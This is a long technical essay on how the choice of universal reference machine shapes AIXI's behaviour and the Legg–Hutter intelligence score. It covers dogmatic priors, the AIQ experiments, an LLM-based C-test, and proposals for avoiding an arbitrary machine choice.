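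In his thesis, Leike gave another version of the proof, which also works for classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself. It pairs each environment with a twin that behaves identically until the agent departs from $\pi$ and then gives reward 0 forever. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the prior gives the twin at least nine times the weight of the original. The agent may learn which pair of environments fits its experience, but it cannot learn which member of the pair it is in as long as it follows $\pi$.

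### How closely the agent can imitate a policy

The theorem has a condition, that the agent expects more than $\varepsilon$ from $\pi$. The condition could fail after a run of bad rewards, and the agent might then do something else. Leike and Hutter get around this by making the threshold small enough. For any computable policy $\pi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, they find a universal mixture $\xi'$ such that every $\xi'$-optimal policy satisfies

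$$\big|V^{\pi^*_{\xi'}}_{\nu} - V^{\pi}_{\nu}\big| < \varepsilon$$

in every environment $\nu$, even one that no program can compute. In this formula $\nu$ stands for an arbitrary environment, and the values are those at the start of the agent's life.

The proof uses discounting. If two policies agree for the first $k$ steps, their values differ by at most the share of the discount weight that remains after step $k$, so it is enough to make the agent follow $\pi$ for the first $k$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the remaining share is $0.9^k$, which drops below 0.01 at $k = 44$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it takes 459 steps.

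There are only finitely many histories of that length. After each of them the agent expects a positive reward from $\pi$, because some computable environment produces exactly that history and then gives reward 1 forever. Leike and Hutter choose a threshold below the smallest of these expected rewards. This may require a very lopsided prior. If the smallest expected reward, perhaps after 44 rewards of 0 in a row, is one in a million, then $\xi$ must get less than a millionth of the punishing environment's weight.

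An agent with a finite lifetime can be made to imitate any deterministic policy exactly, because some universal prior makes that policy's action the only optimal one after every history the policy can produce. This holds even if no program computes the policy, since a finite table can list all its actions during the agent's lifetime. The indifference prior makes all policies optimal at once, so an agent using it could still do well by luck if its rule for breaking ties happened to be a good one. With the priors described here, one can choose a bad policy first and then find a prior that requires the agent to follow it.

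### What AIXI does with such a prior

Leike and Hutter asked whether AIXI, even if it does not succeed in every computable environment, at least succeeds at simpler tasks. They could not conclude that it does for any of the tasks they considered without further assumptions about the reference machine.

Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess and 0 for each wrong one. Let $\pi$ be a policy that guesses every third bit correctly and gets the others wrong. Its average reward is 1/3, which is above a threshold of 0.1, so AIXI with the dogmatic prior for $\pi$ also guesses only a third of the bits correctly. Flipping a coin would get about half of them right. Even if the environments in $\xi$ that fit the agent's experience predict the next bit almost perfectly, it will still guess wrong whenever $\pi$ does, because a correct guess would depart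 from $\pi$.

In a Markov decision process, the same kind of prior can keep AIXI in any loop that gives some reward. A robot that gets a small reward each time it circles a room might never open the door to a room with larger rewards. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines, the prior can make the agent play one machine forever as long as that machine pays out now and then. The constructions also apply to other Bayesian agents. Leike writes that any Bayesian mixture over environments that do not allow recovery from mistakes is vulnerable if one can reweight the prior arbitrarily.

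AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI, has an additional weakness. It considers only programs up to a certain length, runs each for a limited time, and uses one only if it can find a short enough proof that the program never overstates the value of its own policy. Leike constructed a reference machine for which AIXI*tl* finds no such proof for any program, and called the resulting prior the *Gödel prior*.

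At step $k$, this machine first spends $k$ steps looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which AIXI*tl* also uses for its proofs. If it finds one, every program claims a value of 2, although no value can exceed 1. Otherwise the machine runs its program as usual, so if the axioms are consistent, its outputs are always the same as an ordinary machine's. But a proof that some program never overstates its value would also prove that the search never succeeds, and so that the axioms are consistent. Gödel showed that these axioms cannot prove their own consistency if they are consistent, so AIXI*tl* never finds a usable program, however much time and memory it has.

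Unlike the dogmatic prior, this example keeps the weights of the environments the same and changes only what one can prove about them. The new machine would make no difference to AIXI itself, which does not rely on proofs.

### When the dogmatic prior has no effect

A dogmatic prior can deter an agent only if the agent cares about future rewards. Hutter proved in his 2005 book that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it considers only the reward at the current step. Leike and Hutter note that threats of future punishment cannot deter such an agent.

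How far ahead the agent looks can determine whether it departs from $\pi$. Suppose $\pi$ guesses every third bit correctly, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the ordinary environments in $\xi$ make the agent 99% sure that the next guess of $\pi$ is wrong. If only the current step counts, following $\pi$ has value 0.01 and giving the other answer has value $0.091 \times 0.99$, or about 0.09, so the agent departs from $\pi$. If it then gets a reward of 1, this rules out the punishing environment, whose weight drops to zero. If the agent looks far ahead, following $\pi$ has value about 1/3, because $\pi$ will be right about later bits, so the agent follows $\pi$ even though its next guess is probably wrong.

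The other exception is Hutter's convergence result for a mixture over only ergodic Markov decision processes, which holds for any prior if the effective horizon grows without limit. No punishment in this class can be permanent, but it can last a long time, so the result also depends on the horizon.

Suppose $\alpha$ always gives reward 0.2. The agent assigns weight 10/11 to an environment in which taking $\beta$ leads to 1,000 steps of reward 0 and then back to the start, and weight 1/11 to one in which $\beta$ gives reward 1 forever. With geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards after the 1,000 steps carry only about 0.00004 of the total discount weight. Trying $\beta$ therefore has an expected value of 0.091, about the same as if the punishment were permanent. This is less than 0.2, so the agent stays with $\alpha$ at every age.

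Suppose the discount weights are $\gamma_t = t^{-2}$, so that the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. At step 100,000, the next 1,000 steps carry only 1% of the remaining weight. Trying $\beta$ and going back to $\alpha$ after the punishment is then worth $0.909 \times 0.99 \times 0.2 + 0.091$, or about 0.27. This is more than the 0.2 from staying with $\alpha$, so the agent tries $\beta$. With these weights, any punishment of a fixed length eventually becomes too short to deter the agent. Leike confirms that the condition on the horizon is necessary, since a dogmatic prior can keep a Bayesian agent with a bounded horizon from becoming optimal even in ergodic processes.

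This exception does not help AIXI much, because its prior also includes environments that are not ergodic. Even in an ergodic world, AIXI may give most of its weight to an environment in which taking $\beta$ leads to reward 0 forever. A longer horizon then makes no difference, because the value of trying $\beta$ remains at most 0.091.

### Why a bad prior is worse for an agent than for a predictor

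Changing a predictor's reference machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. The dogmatic prior shows why agents have no similar invariance theorem.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the dogmatic prior leaves every environment at least a twentieth of its earlier weight. Dividing the weight of the true environment by 20 raises the upper bound on a predictor's errors by only $\log_2 20$, a little more than four. Even if the predictor starts out 91% sure of a false theory, it sees the next symbol whatever it guesses, so the theory loses weight whenever it predicts badly.

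An agent with the same prior may never recover. Suppose that AIXI with the mixture $\xi$ takes $\beta$ and gets a reward of 1 at every step, while AIXI with $\xi'$ takes $\alpha$ and gets 0.2 at every step. Then the number of steps on which the second agent does worse has no limit. A theorem that bounded the loss from switching machines by a constant in every environment would have to rule this out.

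The prior determines how an agent interprets its evidence, as it does in a predictor, but it also determines the agent's actions and therefore which evidence the agent gets. Someone who is 91% sure that crossing a river is fatal will not cross it, and living on the near side for another twenty years will not change that percentage. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. Because of discounting, an agent has to start collecting rewards early, when it knows little and relies mostly on its prior. If it then explores too little, the prior's biases persist.

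This is consistent with the theorem that an agent learns the value of its own policy, since the agent that always takes $\alpha$ correctly predicts its reward of 0.2. Accurate predictions therefore do not show that an agent is behaving well or that its prior was reasonable.

These agents act correctly given what they believe. If it were 91% likely that any departure from $\pi$ led to hell, then following $\pi$ would be the right choice. But this defense of AIXI works just as well for an agent that takes the same useless action forever as for one that explores sensibly. Leike and Hutter wrote that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain".

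Their proofs show that some universal priors make AIXI behave badly, so universality alone does not guarantee good behaviour. They do not show that AIXI would behave badly with an ordinary programming language as its reference machine. Whether a sensible choice of machine can exclude the bad priors is a separate question.

Recent work still treats the lack of guarantees as a problem. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to goals other than reward, notes that objective guarantees of optimality or convergence are difficult to prove for universal agents because they cannot rely on simplifying assumptions like the Markov property. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extend AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. They note that such an agent's predictions converge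 to the truth if its hypotheses include the true universe, meaning the agent together with its environment, and they spend much of the paper looking for a class of hypotheses and a prior that meet this condition.

A single departure from $\pi$ could free an agent from a dogmatic prior. If someone forced the agent to take $\beta$ once and it got a reward of 1, the punishing environment would immediately lose all its weight. For this reason, a commenter on *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, suggested a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try various actions.

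## How the Legg–Hutter score depends on the reference machine

AIXI and the Legg–Hutter score use the same kind of weights, so a reference machine that distorts AIXI's behaviour can also distort the score. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine or animal. They surveyed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, then proposed their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

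The formula follows this sentence closely. Rewards stand for goals, because an examiner can attach a reward to winning a game, solving a puzzle or almost anything else. The range of environments includes every one that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all get the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter set the weights using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

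Legg and Hutter argued that intelligence tests already reward Occam's razor. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but a tester would mark that answer wrong. They did not think that following the razor always gives the best result. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" Whoever says yes gets the note, until the thirteenth, when the man shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live, but Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer. They want a test that rewards the razor on average.

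The resulting score puts simple agents in a sensible order, on a single scale that does not depend on human culture. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have worked well scores higher, one whose table goes back two steps scores higher still, one that also plans two steps ahead scores higher again, and AIXI scores highest.

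Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine can change the weight of an environment by a constant factor, and that this can change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines are simple.

The constant factor only weakly limits how much a policy's score can change between reference machines. If an interpreter for one machine takes 10 bits on another, an environment's weight can be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times smaller on the second machine. A policy that scores 0.5 on the first machine is then guaranteed only a score of at least about 0.0005 on the second.

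### One action can decide the score

Leike and Hutter showed how far the score can move with a very simple environment. In $\nu$, taking action $\alpha$ first leads to heaven and taking action $\beta$ first leads to hell. Let $\xi$ be any universal mixture, and define

$$\xi' = 0.999\,\nu + 0.001\,\xi$$

Every environment keeps at least a thousandth of its earlier weight, so $\xi'$ is also a universal mixture. Under $\xi'$, a policy that starts with $\alpha$ scores more than 0.999, and one that starts with $\beta$ scores less than 0.001. No deterministic policy scores in between, but a policy that flips a coin to choose its first action scores about 0.5. A policy's later actions, across all the environments of $\xi$, can change its score by at most 0.001.

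If we swap the two actions, $\beta$ leads to heaven and $\alpha$ to hell. Suppose that "always $\alpha$" scores 0.3 under $\xi$ and a learner that starts with $\beta$ scores 0.7.

| Mixture | "Always $\alpha$" | Learner that starts with $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\xi$ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.999 on "$\alpha$ leads to heaven" | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |
| 0.999 on "$\beta$ leads to heaven" | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |

A less extreme weight can also reverse a ranking. If the environment in which $\alpha$ leads to heaven has weight $q$, "always $\alpha$" scores $q + 0.3(1-q)$ and the learner scores $0.7(1-q)$, so "always $\alpha$" ranks higher once $q$ exceeds about 0.29. If the two original scores had differed by only 0.01, a weight of about 1% would have been enough.

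### AIXI near the bottom and "do nothing" near the top

The same construction works against AIXI. For the version of AIXI that uses some mixture $\xi$, we can define an environment in which its first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. If the new machine gives this environment a weight of 0.99, this AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Like the buddy environments, this one is computable even though AIXI is not. The construction works against any deterministic policy.

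One can also keep the score fixed and change the machine that AIXI uses. Leike and Hutter proved that, for any score, some version of AIXI comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value. The proof needs a computable policy that scores very badly.

The policy that minimises expected reward in $\xi$ has the lowest score. Finding it is as hard as finding AIXI, because replacing every reward $r$ by $1-r$ turns one problem into the other. No program can reach the lowest or the highest score exactly, but a program can come arbitrarily close to the score of any policy by using a lookup table. The table lists the policy's action after every history of up to $k$ steps, and after step $k$ the program always takes the same action. Only rewards after step $k$ can make the two scores differ, and discounting makes that difference as small as one likes if $k$ is large enough.

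To come within 0.01, the table has to cover 44 steps if $\gamma = 0.9$, as before, and 459 steps if $\gamma = 0.99$. With two possible percepts at each step, the first table has about 18 trillion entries and the second about $10^{138}$. Nobody could store the second table, but it is finite, so some program contains it.

The rest of the proof uses the dogmatic prior, which can make AIXI imitate any computable policy arbitrarily closely in every environment. Some table scores within 0.005 of the minimum, and some dogmatic prior makes AIXI's score match the table's to within 0.005. With this prior, AIXI scores within 0.01 of the minimum, even though it has the highest possible score on its own machine.

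The lookup table copies AIXI for 459 steps and scores within 0.01 of it without any learning or planning. Legg and Hutter would accept this, since they say they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside as long as it performs well. Still, a high score does not imply that an agent will go on learning. The table stops responding to its percepts at step 460, but by then discounting is so heavy that this barely affects the score.

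Finally, any computable policy can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter's example is the policy "do nothing". If the score uses a dogmatic prior for this policy, AIXI with the same prior has the highest score by definition. This AIXI imitates "do nothing" almost perfectly, so "do nothing" scores almost as high.

The policy that a dogmatic prior favors need not score high in absolute terms. Suppose "do nothing" scores 0.2 with an ordinary mixture. With the dogmatic prior it still scores 0.2, once we scale the weights to add up to 1, because the punishing environment treats an agent that does nothing exactly as the ordinary mixture does. The dogmatic prior instead lowers the scores of other policies. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a policy that departs from "do nothing" at the first step scores at most 0.0099.

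A high absolute score is just as easy to arrange. If the reference machine gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which doing nothing at the first step leads to heaven, the policy "do nothing" scores more than 0.999. That is within 0.001 of the maximum, because no score reaches 1.

### A version of the score that one can compute

These results show that some machines give absurd rankings, but not that an ordinary programming language would. One way to find out is to choose a language and test some agents. Nobody can compute the exact score, because no program computes Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided this by drawing programs at random. If coin flips choose the bits of a program, a program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so a plain average over the sampled programs already favours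 short ones. They called this average the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

Legg and Veness used BF, a minimal language with eight symbols, as their reference language. At each step, a BF program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward, which the test scales to between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could be stochastic. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 computation steps in one cycle and programs that did not both read and write. The second rule excludes the shortest programs for heaven and hell, which do not need to read the agent's actions.

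In the AIQ test, the first bit of each program determines whether its rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero. This also prevents the simplest way of rigging the score. An action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the same environment with negated rewards, and the two cancel out if they have the same weight.

This safeguard does not prevent a slightly more complicated version, in which the first reward reveals which twin the agent is in. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1. In the original, the first reward is 1, and then $\alpha$ leads to heaven and $\beta$ to hell. In the twin, the first reward is 0, and then $\alpha$ leads to hell and $\beta$ to heaven. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that takes $\alpha$ after a 1 and $\beta$ after a 0 averages 0.95 over the pair, and a policy that does the opposite averages 0.05. Swapping $\alpha$ and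 $\beta$ in both environments reverses the ranking. So even with the safeguard, the ranking depends on which environments have short programs.

Legg and Veness compared six agents:

- Random chooses its actions at random.
- Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations.
- Q(0) and Q(λ) are forms of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation.
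- HLQ(λ) works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI that plans by simulating possible futures.

After 100,000 steps per environment, the agents' scores rose in the order listed, as Legg and Veness had expected, with Q(λ) above Q(0). In shorter runs, all the scores were lower, and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking while the others stayed in the same order. MC-AIXI's model of the world is the most complex of the six and takes the longest to learn. The ranking therefore depended on the length of the test, even with the language fixed.

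They then changed the number of symbols, the size of the observations, the order of reward and observation on the output tape, the discounting and the time limit. These changes did not alter the results qualitatively, although larger action and observation spaces slowed learning. But every variant used BF, so the experiment gives little evidence about what a different language would do. They thought a language like Lisp would favour environments with a compact description in terms of lists, and a language like Prolog would favour logical rules.

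Legg and Veness also searched for each learning agent's best settings on this same test, which gave those agents an advantage that is not part of the formula. Much of the weight fell on very short programs. Almost 40% of the sampled programs had ten symbols or fewer, while many programs of about thirty symbols seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness.

Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiment. Freq and the three Q-learning agents performed much as before, but MC-AIXI got different scores. As before, changing the observations made no qualitative difference, but changing the number of actions had some effect, contrary to the original report. He judged the test reliable overall, but dependent on the reference machine and sensitive to its settings. In a review, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018),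 he still called it the most suitable candidate for a practical test.

In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) used AIQ to compare Q-learning with two deep reinforcement learning methods, which train neural networks by trial and error. The methods' best scores were similar after enough training but differed greatly after short training. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025) added a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*.

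The rankings of simple agents have mostly stayed the same when the test's settings changed. The exceptions involve the length of the test, the number of actions and the most complex agent. Repeating the test with the same agents in a second, quite different language would check the theorems more directly.

### A language model as the reference machine

A recent test bases its reference machine on human language instead. The C-test of 1998, a predecessor of the Legg–Hutter score, asked people and programs to continue letter sequences. It measured the difficulty of a sequence by the length and running time of programs that generate it on a very simple machine. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026), who co-authored the C-test, replaces that machine with a frozen large language model and treats prompts as its programs.

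A sequence such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" has no short description on a minimal machine. For a language model, the prompt "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is enough. The cost of a prompt is the number of bits needed to encode it under the model's own probabilities, given the terms already shown, so a prompt in ordinary words costs less than an odd one. The difficulty of an item is then the lowest value, over all prompts that produce the right continuation, of

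$$\text{cost of the prompt in bits} + \log_2(\text{number of tokens the model uses})$$

where tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes. A prompt that costs 20 bits and takes 1,024 tokens to run gives a difficulty of 30 bits. A systematic search through all programs would need at most about $2^{30}$ steps to find it, or roughly a billion, and each further bit doubles this number.

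Items must also have only one reasonable answer. For "a, b, b, c, c", the rule "the $n$th letter $n$ times" predicts another c, while "one a, then each later letter twice" predicts d. Neither rule is much simpler than the other, so the test excludes the sequence. An item is acceptable only if the simplest prompt that fits the visible terms and all fitting prompts that are nearly as simple predict the same next term.

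Hernández-Orallo used models with 14 billion parameters as reference machines and gave the items to twelve language models. The rank correlation between an item's difficulty and the models' performance on it was −0.79. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. With only twelve models, the true value of this second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9, but the result suggests that the choice of reference machines is not eccentric.

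Measuring difficulty with a frozen model fixes the reference machine by convention. Anyone who uses the same model gets the same difficulties, but another model would give different ones. Hernández-Orallo notes that some models are better at recalling facts and others at applying rules. The test also gives up the independence from human culture that Legg and Hutter wanted. Hernández-Orallo considers this an advantage, and he criticises SuperARC, a rival test that uses mostly binary sequences, for treating shared cultural knowledge as contamination.

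The new C-test avoids the worst problems of the Legg–Hutter score partly because it measures less. The model only has to continue a sequence, so no answer can trap it in a permanent state without reward or prevent it from seeing later questions. Legg and Hutter criticized the original C-test mainly for being static and limited to passive environments.

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, starts from the Legg–Hutter formula, calls it practically uncomputable, and replaces it with a finite list of tasks, each weighted by its difficulty instead of by program length. The new score is easy to compute, but someone has to choose the tasks and their weights. If one agent is better at some tasks and another is better at others, those choices determine which scores higher.

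### Should simple environments count for more?

Some critics reject weighting environments by simplicity, so even a perfect reference machine would not satisfy everyone. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to measure decisions across many environments, but they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They find the word "simplicity" too vague, and they point out that simple and complex things exist side by side, such as elementary particles and galaxies.

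Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from decision theory, which first rules out any option that another option dominates. Almost everyone accepts this step. Dominitz and Manski argue that there are reasonable ways to choose among the remaining options, but no uniquely best one. In the class of all computable environments, the first step rules out nothing, since every policy is Pareto optimal. Any ranking of agents in this class therefore comes entirely from the weights, which they consider unjustified.

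This objection has a partial answer. The weights add up to at most 1, so no more than a thousand environments can have a weight of 0.001 or more, and a similar limit holds for any other positive weight. So whatever the weights are, the largest weight among environments of complexity $n$ or more must shrink to zero as $n$ grows, and some preference for simplicity is unavoidable in the long run. But this is a very weak constraint, and every dogmatic prior satisfies it. It does not determine which environments should count as simple, or justify halving the weight with each extra bit.

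Another defence treats simplicity as useful for learning. Dominitz and Manski quote a 2025 paper by Sterkenburg, who uses statistical learning theory to justify Occam's razor without assuming that the true hypothesis is simple. This may be a good reason for a learner to prefer simple hypotheses, but justifying the Legg–Hutter score requires a separate reason for an examiner to give more weight to success in simple environments.

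"No free lunch" theorems show that equal weights are not a neutral alternative. Suppose an agent acts for two steps with two possible actions, and each reward is 0 or 1 depending on the actions so far. Each environment assigns a reward to each of the two first actions and each of the four pairs of actions, so there are $2^6 = 64$ environments. If all 64 have the same weight, every policy has an expected total reward of exactly 1. The first reward doesn't help the agent choose its second action, because for either choice, the next reward is 1 in exactly half of the environments consistent with the first reward. The indifference prior has the same effect with a universal mixture.

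Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) proves a no-free-lunch result for a version of the Legg–Hutter measure that uses finite-state machines instead of Turing machines. It also shows that the original measure cannot be unbiased without some constraint on the reference machine. Hibbard took these results as a reason to look for a less abstract measure. A score can rank agents only by favouring some environments, so the choice of which to favour needs to be justified.

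Legg and Veness accepted that some reference machines are bad, but replied that a fairly simple and natural one should give sensible results. BF was the first and only machine they had tried. This gave them some hope that it was not special, though they acknowledged that it was a single data point.

They also suggested that a very powerful agent such as AIXI would score highly on any machine if it could first train on sample environments. This works well against the environment that punishes AIXI's first action, because after going to hell once in practice, the agent would know to start with a different action in the test. It is less convincing for AIXI with a dogmatic prior. If this agent chooses its own actions during training and expects that deviating from its favourite policy would put it in hell for all later episodes, it will follow that policy in every practice run and learn nothing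 about the alternatives.

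## The view that a sensible reference machine is enough

A defender of AIXI can accept all these theorems and still think they matter little. Every learner needs a prior, so AIXI is not unusual in behaving badly with a bad one. Nobody would choose a reference machine whose prior puts most of its weight on environments where any departure from "do nothing" leads to hell. And an agent that starts out ignorant can't be expected to do better than maximise expected reward under a reasonable prior.

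The first claim is hard to dispute. The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner that gives every possibility the same weight learns nothing about cases it has not seen. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) add in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that experience with earlier problems cannot replace a prior, because working out which problems tend to come up is another learning problem of the same kind.

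The defence also holds that an agent is not at fault for stopping exploration. Suppose that theories A and B both fit all the evidence, and that an experiment could tell them apart but would destroy everything if A were true. Life without the experiment has value 0.5. The experiment raises this to 0.6 if B is true and lowers it to 0 if A is true. A Bayesian agent runs the experiment only if it gives A a probability below 1/6. A rule that made every agent run it eventually, whatever its prior, would be reckless. On this view, an agent that refuses to try $\beta$ because it is 91% sure of hell is reasoning correctly from a wrong belief.

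This defence is more modest than Hutter's original position because it gives up his descriptions of AIXI as "parameter-free" and "unbiased". It also needs a way to tell reasonable machines from unreasonable ones without assuming a particular machine.

### The dogmatic prior on an ordinary machine

An ordinary programming language seems to avoid the dogmatic prior. A program for an environment that punishes departures from "always take $\alpha$" needs extra code to check the agent's actions and switch the reward to 0. If this code takes 20 bits, the punishing version of an environment has about a millionth of the weight of the plain version, so it lowers the expected value of trying $\beta$ by only about a millionth. An equally short program punishes the agent for taking $\alpha$, so the two effects partly cancel.

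This makes good behaviour plausible but does not prove it. A proof would have to add up the effects of infinitely many environments, whose exact weights no program can compute. It would also have to account for the fact that two sensible languages can lead to different actions. In the earlier example with two environments, $\nu_1$ was three times as likely as $\nu_2$, and $\beta$ was the better choice. In a language where $\nu_2$ takes one more bit to describe, $\nu_1$ is six times as likely and $\alpha$ is better. If the first action determines all later rewards and $\nu_2$ is the true environment, the extra bit changes the agent's reward from 1 forever to 0 forever.

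### Asking for short interpreters

Sunehag and Hutter warned in 2014 that a bad choice of machine could have drastic consequences. One response is to allow only machines that are close to an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter consider two such requirements. The first, from Hutter's 2005 book, is that the new machine $U'$ has a short interpreter on some reference machine $U$. The second is that $U$ has a short interpreter on $U'$.

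If the interpreter for $U'$ on $U$ is short, $U'$ cannot have very short programs for environments that are very complicated on $U$. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the lengths of the interpreters for their own bad machines, where $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for $U$ on $U$ itself:

| Bad machine $U'$ | Bits to run $U'$ on $U$ | Bits to run $U$ on $U'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime $m$ | $K(U) + K(m)$ + constant | $m$ |
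| Dogmatic prior for policy $\pi$ | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ + constant | $\lceil -\log_2 \varepsilon \rceil$ |

The requirements work well against the indifference prior. With a lifetime of a million steps, the bound on the length of an interpreter for $U$ on the bad machine is a million bits. No interpreter can be much shorter, because the bad machine has no programs of a million bits or fewer.

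Limits on the length of the interpreter for $U$ do not work against the dogmatic prior. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the dogmatic machine can run $U$ using a prefix of only 4 bits. For example, 0000 can switch off the punishment for departing from $\pi$, while the other fifteen prefixes leave it on. A limit would have to be under 4 bits to exclude this machine.

Limiting the length of the other interpreter, which runs $U'$ on $U$, helps a little more. The bound on its length includes $K(\pi)$, so a limit might exclude dogmas about complex policies, but "always take the first action" has a very short description. An environment's weight on $U'$ is at most $2^c$ times its weight on $U$ if the interpreter is $c$ bits long. If punishing environments have a millionth of the weight on $U$ and nearly all of it on $U'$, the interpreter needs about 20 bits, so a limit of 15 bits would exclude this machine.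 But an interpreter for Lisp written in BF, the language of Legg and Veness's test, would take far more than 15 bits, so the same limit would exclude most ordinary languages as well.

Both requirements also depend on $U$. If the dogmatic machine were the reference instead, it would pass its own test with 0 bits, and $U$ would pass the test for running $U$ on the reference machine with 4 bits. Leike and Hutter conclude that the requirements only move the choice to the reference machine.

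### Doing without a chosen machine

In 2010 Müller tried to avoid choosing any machine. If a machine is fed random bits, there is some probability that they begin with an interpreter for another machine, and from then on the first machine behaves like the other one. A four-bit interpreter comes up with probability 1/16, and a longer one is less likely. Repeating this gives a random walk from machine to machine. The shares of time the walk spends at each machine in the long run, called a stationary distribution, would be a prior over machines that nobody had to pick.

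With only two machines, the method gives a sensible answer. Suppose an interpreter for the dogmatic machine takes 60 bits on $U$, and one for $U$ takes 4 bits on the dogmatic machine. The walk then moves from the dogmatic machine to $U$ with probability $2^{-4}$ and back with probability $2^{-60}$, so it spends less than $10^{-16}$ of its time at the dogmatic machine.

However, no stationary distribution exists over the set of all universal machines. Random walks on infinite sets often lack one. For example, if someone steps left or right along an endless line according to coin flips, the share of time they spend at any one place shrinks toward zero. Leike and Hutter call Müller's attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful".

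Another idea is to hedge by giving every universal machine some weight and averaging their priors. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that this does not narrow the choice, because different weightings of all the machines produce exactly the same set of priors as single machines do.

Half of the proof is simple, because an average of universal mixtures still gives everything computable a positive weight. For the other half, take any universal mixture $\xi$ and any average $c$ over all machines. A program can approximate $c$ from below, so $\xi$ already gives it some weight, say more than 0.001. Remove 0.001 of $c$ from $\xi$ and rescale the rest, which gives another universal mixture $\xi'$. Then

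$$\xi = 0.999\,\xi' + 0.001\,c$$

so $\xi$ is itself an average over all machines, with nearly all of the weight on a machine for $\xi'$. Young proved this for prediction, but the same steps work for environments that respond to actions. A dogmatic prior is therefore also an average over all machines. Young concludes that if some class of machines is especially good for induction, the weights on machines in that class cannot be arbitrary. Someone then has to choose the weights instead of the machine.

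One could also keep only the conclusions that hold for every machine. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, use this rule while debating a theory in which algorithmic probability determines the chances of an observer's next experience. They count a statement about chances as a claim of the theory only if it does not depend on the choice of universal machine. The rule allows many conclusions about prediction, since every universal mixture eventually predicts well. It allows almost none about AIXI's behaviour, because for any computable policy there is a machine on which AIXI follows that policy as long as the rewards are not too low. Still, AIXI learns the value of its own policy on every machine.

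Finally, one can treat the choice of reference machine as a convention. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) presents a theory of how much work different systems need to reach the same results. It calls the reference machine a "fundamental" choice and uses one fixed machine to compare description lengths. This is enough for comparing systems consistently, but it doesn't show that an agent built on that machine would behave well.

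### An agreed machine plus human knowledge

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity depends on the language, and they make use of this. They fix a universal machine and give it access to a store of background information, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. A program of a few lines can then download a Python interpreter, a dataset or a trained language model. A short command can also print *Hamlet*, which would otherwise require a program containing the whole play in compressed form. So a description is short if it is easy to give from the observer's position, which they call the observer's information vantage point.

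Their main theorem compares this predictor with any rival. It measures errors by log loss: a predictor that gave probability 1/2 to what happened loses 1 bit, and one that gave it 1/8 loses 3 bits. Let $q$ be the store, $p$ the rival's code and $x$ the data. Up to a constant that depends only on the fixed machine,

$$\text{loss of the universal predictor} - \text{loss of the rival} \;\leq\; \text{information in } p \text{ about } x \text{ that is not in } q$$

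A rival predictor whose code contains next year's sports results can easily predict those results better. If its code contains 300 bits of information about the data that the store lacks, its advantage is at most about 300 bits. A very long random string in its code gives no advantage, because the string is unrelated to the data. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information about the data, so nobody can design a much better predictor without knowing something that is not in the store.

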